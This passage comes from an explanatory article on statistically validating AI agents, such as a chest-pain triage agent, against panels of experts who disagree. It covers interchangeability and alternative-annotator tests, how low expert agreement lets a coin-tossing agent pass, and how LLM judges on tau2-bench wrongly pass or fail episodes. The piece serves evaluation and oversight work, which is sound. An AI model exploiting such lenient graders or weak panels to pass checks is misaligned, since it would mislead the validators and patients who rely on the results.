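In experiments with six language models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. An overall pass could still hide a weakness. On photographs of skin lesions, one model passed against all six annotators overall, but when Calderon and colleagues tested each feature separately, the models did well on color and struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

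### Swapping the agent into the panel

Interchangeability testing, which the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski developed for medical imaging, checks whether replacing an expert with the system would lower agreement by more than a set margin. Its simplest form compares the rate of agreement between two experts with the rate between an expert and the system.

For the same 100 patients, two doctors chosen at random agree on all 80 undisputed patients and a third of the time on the other 20, for an overall agreement rate of 86.7%. The agent and a randomly chosen doctor agree 85.7% of the time. Replacing one of the two doctors with the agent therefore lowers agreement by 1.0 percentage point.

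The validator calculates a confidence interval from the change in agreement for each patient. This change is −1 for the six patients on whom the agent contradicts everyone, +1/3 for the 15 on whom it joins a majority of two, and 0 for the rest. The average is −0.010 with a standard error of 0.028, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5.

If the validator allows a loss of at most 5 points, the agent does not pass, because the data can't rule out a loss of 6.5. With 400 patients in the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.7, and the agent would pass. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of patients, and three other doctors might give a different result.

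The agent passed the alternative annotator test on the same data because that test's margin was four times as wide. Apart from the margin, the two tests measure nearly the same thing when there are three experts and two possible answers. The three differences in the table average 0.01, which is the 1-point loss in agreement.

Both calculations are simplest when every expert rates every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of swapping to panels whose members rate different cases. A program draws a random sample of cases, allowing repeats, and picks three expert labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per case with the model's, and calculates alpha again. The program repeats this a few hundred times, and the model passes if the drop in alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

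For panels of three, the default margin is 0.1 × (1 − alpha), so the model may add up to 10% to the experts' existing disagreement. An alpha of 0.8 allows a loss of 0.02, and an alpha of 0.3 allows 0.07.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default instructions, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. One set of images had known correct labels, which human annotators matched 94% of the time. On that set, eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer and the experts usually know it.

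### A divided panel sets a lower bar

Disagreement among the experts makes both tests easier for a bad agent to pass. With three experts and two possible answers, an agent that sides with the majority on a disputed case does better than the dissenter and ties with the other two. If it sides with the dissenter, it ties with all three. It can therefore lose to an expert only on unanimous cases, and a panel that disagrees more often has fewer of them.

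Suppose an agent decides by coin toss. If the doctors are unanimous on a share *U* of patients, and each doctor is the odd one out equally often, the expected difference in the alternative annotator test is

*U*/2 − (1 − *U*)/6

For a coin-tossing agent, the expected difference is below the expert margin of 0.2 whenever the doctors are unanimous on fewer than 55% of patients. If they are unanimous on 40%, the expected difference is 0.10, and the agent would usually pass a test with 200 patients.

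Calderon and colleagues recognize that weak annotators can let a model pass, but they argue that high disagreement usually makes passing harder because it adds noise to each comparison. That noise can prevent an undeserved pass in a small test, but its effect shrinks as the validator adds cases.

The tests are harder to pass with more experts. If four doctors out of five would send a patient and the agent agrees with the fifth, it does worse than each of the four. A larger panel therefore removes some of the weakness, but it also penalizes an agent that consistently follows a minority school. An agent that copied any one of Doctors A, B and C would pass against those three, but one that copied Doctor C might fail against a larger panel made up mostly of doctors like A.

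The simplest protection is to require a minimum level of agreement. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass their test when alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That minimum would not be enough for the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.2. If the doctors are unanimous on 40% of patients and send half of all patients overall, their kappa is 0.2, and the coin-tossing agent still usually passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin below 0.1 and more cases when agreement is low, which would stop the agent from passing.

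A validator should also report the agent's errors on undisputed cases separately. In the example, all three doctors agreed on 80 patients, and the agent contradicted them on six, or 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 16%. The agent would still have passed the alternative annotator test if it had contradicted them on 16. The error rate on undisputed cases is harder to misread than a pass, and disagreement among the doctors on other cases doesn't affect it.

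The most serious cases need their own test with a much smaller margin. Patients with a risk of 10% or more may be only a few percent of those with chest pain, so an agent could mishandle all of them and still pass an overall test. The validator should choose these cases before seeing the agent's decisions and include enough of them to measure a low error rate.

Neither test can detect errors that the agent shares with the experts, such as an outdated rule that they all learned. Checking what later happened to the patients can reveal these errors.

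Separate tests for each school or group can reveal problems that an overall result averages out. Omar and colleagues ran such tests on a dataset in which people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. To run the same check on the triage agent, the validator would need at least three doctors from each school.

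### When a model does the grading

Expert panels are expensive, so developers often use an automated grader instead, but it can be a poor substitute. Im had two language models act as customer service agents on 90 tau2-bench tasks. Each model ran every task three times under each of four combinations of safety checks, which produced 2,160 episodes. Im scored every episode with both the benchmark's own method and a language model judge.

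The judge and the benchmark gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of episodes (95% confidence interval 50 to 63%), although the judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. In almost all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

To find out which was closer to human judgment, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 episodes without seeing either verdict, then met to settle their disagreements. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed company policy, and made the right decision about changing data. Im also tested a simple rule that checks only whether the agent changed data when the task called for a change and left it alone when it didn't.

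The table shows how often each method matched the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| Method | Task | Policy | Changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge without it | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

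The judge was barely better than a program that approves everything. On policy, no method beat that program, but the two human raters also disagreed often. After they met to align their criteria, their raw agreement on policy rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.3. The policy results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the methods.

The judge in the table was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. Im also tried the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol on the 120 labeled episodes. Sol passed six of the 11 episodes with forbidden changes to data. Adding the policy document made it stricter but no more accurate. It then caught all 11, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the two people had judged correct in every respect.

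A single agreement figure would not show this change from false acceptance to false rejection. A validator should therefore measure both kinds of error against expert labels, with the same model and instructions that the grading will use. If either changes, the measurement no longer applies.

The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. To use it, a company only has to write down which types of request should lead to a change. But the rule missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule is useful alongside a grader but misses too many errors to replace one.

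### What 300 cases without a failure can show

Validators often want to report that the experts never unanimously rejected what the agent did. If the true rate of unanimous rejection is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.99%. A validator who sees none in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

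The general version is the *rule of three*: after *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A hundred such cases give a limit of about 3%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the experts unanimously reject one of 300 decisions, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The cases have to be independent and come from the same population as the agent's future work. Im's 2,160 episodes contain 24 runs of each of 90 tasks. If an agent had passed them all, a limit of 3/2,160 would be far too low, because an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. Ten versions of each of 30 patient descriptions would not be 300 independent cases either.

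A single expert who misses a problem also prevents a unanimous rejection. If nine doctors all consider a certain kind of decision unacceptable, but each independently misses the problem 5% of the time, all nine will reject such a decision only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). After 300 cases with no unanimous rejection, the upper limit on the rate of these decisions is therefore about 1.6%, not 1%. The validator should also report how many decisions all but one of the experts rejected.

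### What VITAL asks of experts

When experts adjudicate under VITAL, the drug development framework, Burugupalli and colleagues want validators to set the acceptance criteria before testing and record the experts' judgments. Automated graders can help with the volume of work, but when the agent's output influences clinical development, they should only supplement the experts.

Experts should also be able to see how the agent reached its result. An agent that ranks hospitals for a drug trial might read the trial's requirements correctly, retrieve each hospital's past recruitment, and then lose the data on current capacity when one component passes its output to another. An expert who sees only the final ranking may find it plausible.

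How much evidence a validator needs depends on a risk score. The score is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 10, multiplied by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand, and how they could affect patients. A triage agent that makes recommendations based on a patient's circumstances would start at 6. Direct patient care triples that to 18, which counts as "high" risk, but a special rule for patient care raises the rating to "very high". If the agent acted on its own, the risk would be "critical".

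These categories depend on multipliers that Burugupalli and colleagues describe as illustrative, and smaller values moved three of their four example agents down a category. They plan to measure whether independent validators assign the same category to the same agent, but have not yet done so. The amount of evidence required may therefore depend partly on who does the scoring.

VITAL's most useful requirement for a divided panel is that the record of the final decision include material disagreement among the experts and explain how it affected the decision. The record must also name who approved the agent, note any substantive dissent, and list the changes that would reopen the decision. But VITAL sets no panel size or minimum level of agreement, so a panel of two experts who disagree about everything could meet its requirements if the validator documents their disagreement properly.

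### What the certificate should say

A certificate that says only "97% acceptable to experts" leaves out most of what a hospital needs to know. The table lists the minimum.

| Item | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Who the experts were | Whether the panel included the reader's own school of practice, and whether the experts had a stake in the result |
| Which cases they judged | Whether the agent's future patients will be similar |
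| The rule for passing | How much support a decision needed, and who chose that level |
| Shares accepted by all, some and none | How much of the result depends on the rule |
| Reliability | Whether the experts' judgments were stable enough to use |
| Unresolved disputes | Which standard the agent follows where experts differ |

The three shares don't depend on where the validator set the pass mark, so a reader who would have required unanimity can see the result under that standard.

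A statement for the triage agent might read as follows, with invented figures.

> Nine emergency physicians, none of whom works for the developer, judged version 2.3 of the triage agent on 300 adults with chest pain. We drew the patients at random from one year's records at two city hospitals, and all of them lived within 20 minutes of a hospital. Three of the physicians normally send patients to hospital if their estimated risk of a serious heart event is 2% or more, three use 5%, and three use 10%. Each physician independently marked every decision they would accept, and the agent passed a case if at least three accepted its decision. The hospitals' head of emergency medicine chose this rule before the test and also prohibited keeping anyone at home with a risk of 10% or more, which the agent never did. The agent passed 291 cases (97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94 to 99%). All nine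 physicians accepted 246 decisions (82%), and some but not all accepted the other 54 (18%). They did not unanimously reject any, so in similar patients the rate of unanimous rejection is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When the physicians had to choose one action, their alpha was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.69), and on 40 cases that they judged again a month later, they repeated their own choice 94% of the time. They disagreed on whether patients with a risk from 2% up to 5% can stay at home. The agent keeps these patients at home, and most of the physicians who use a 2% threshold rejected 41 of these decisions. We also tested the agent on the records of 150 patients who had a serious heart event within 30 days, and it sent 146 of them to hospital. The four it kept at home had estimated risks below 5%, and a 2% threshold would have sent three of them. This result does not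 apply to children, to patients who live further from a hospital, or to later versions of the agent. Any change to the model, its instructions or its threshold requires a new test.

A hospital that uses a 2% threshold can see from this statement that the agent, as configured, is unsuitable for it despite the 97%. The hospital could ask the developer to lower the threshold, but the agent would then need a new test, because the panel never judged it at that setting. It would send more patients to hospital, and some physicians who use a 10% threshold might reject decisions they had no reason to reject before.
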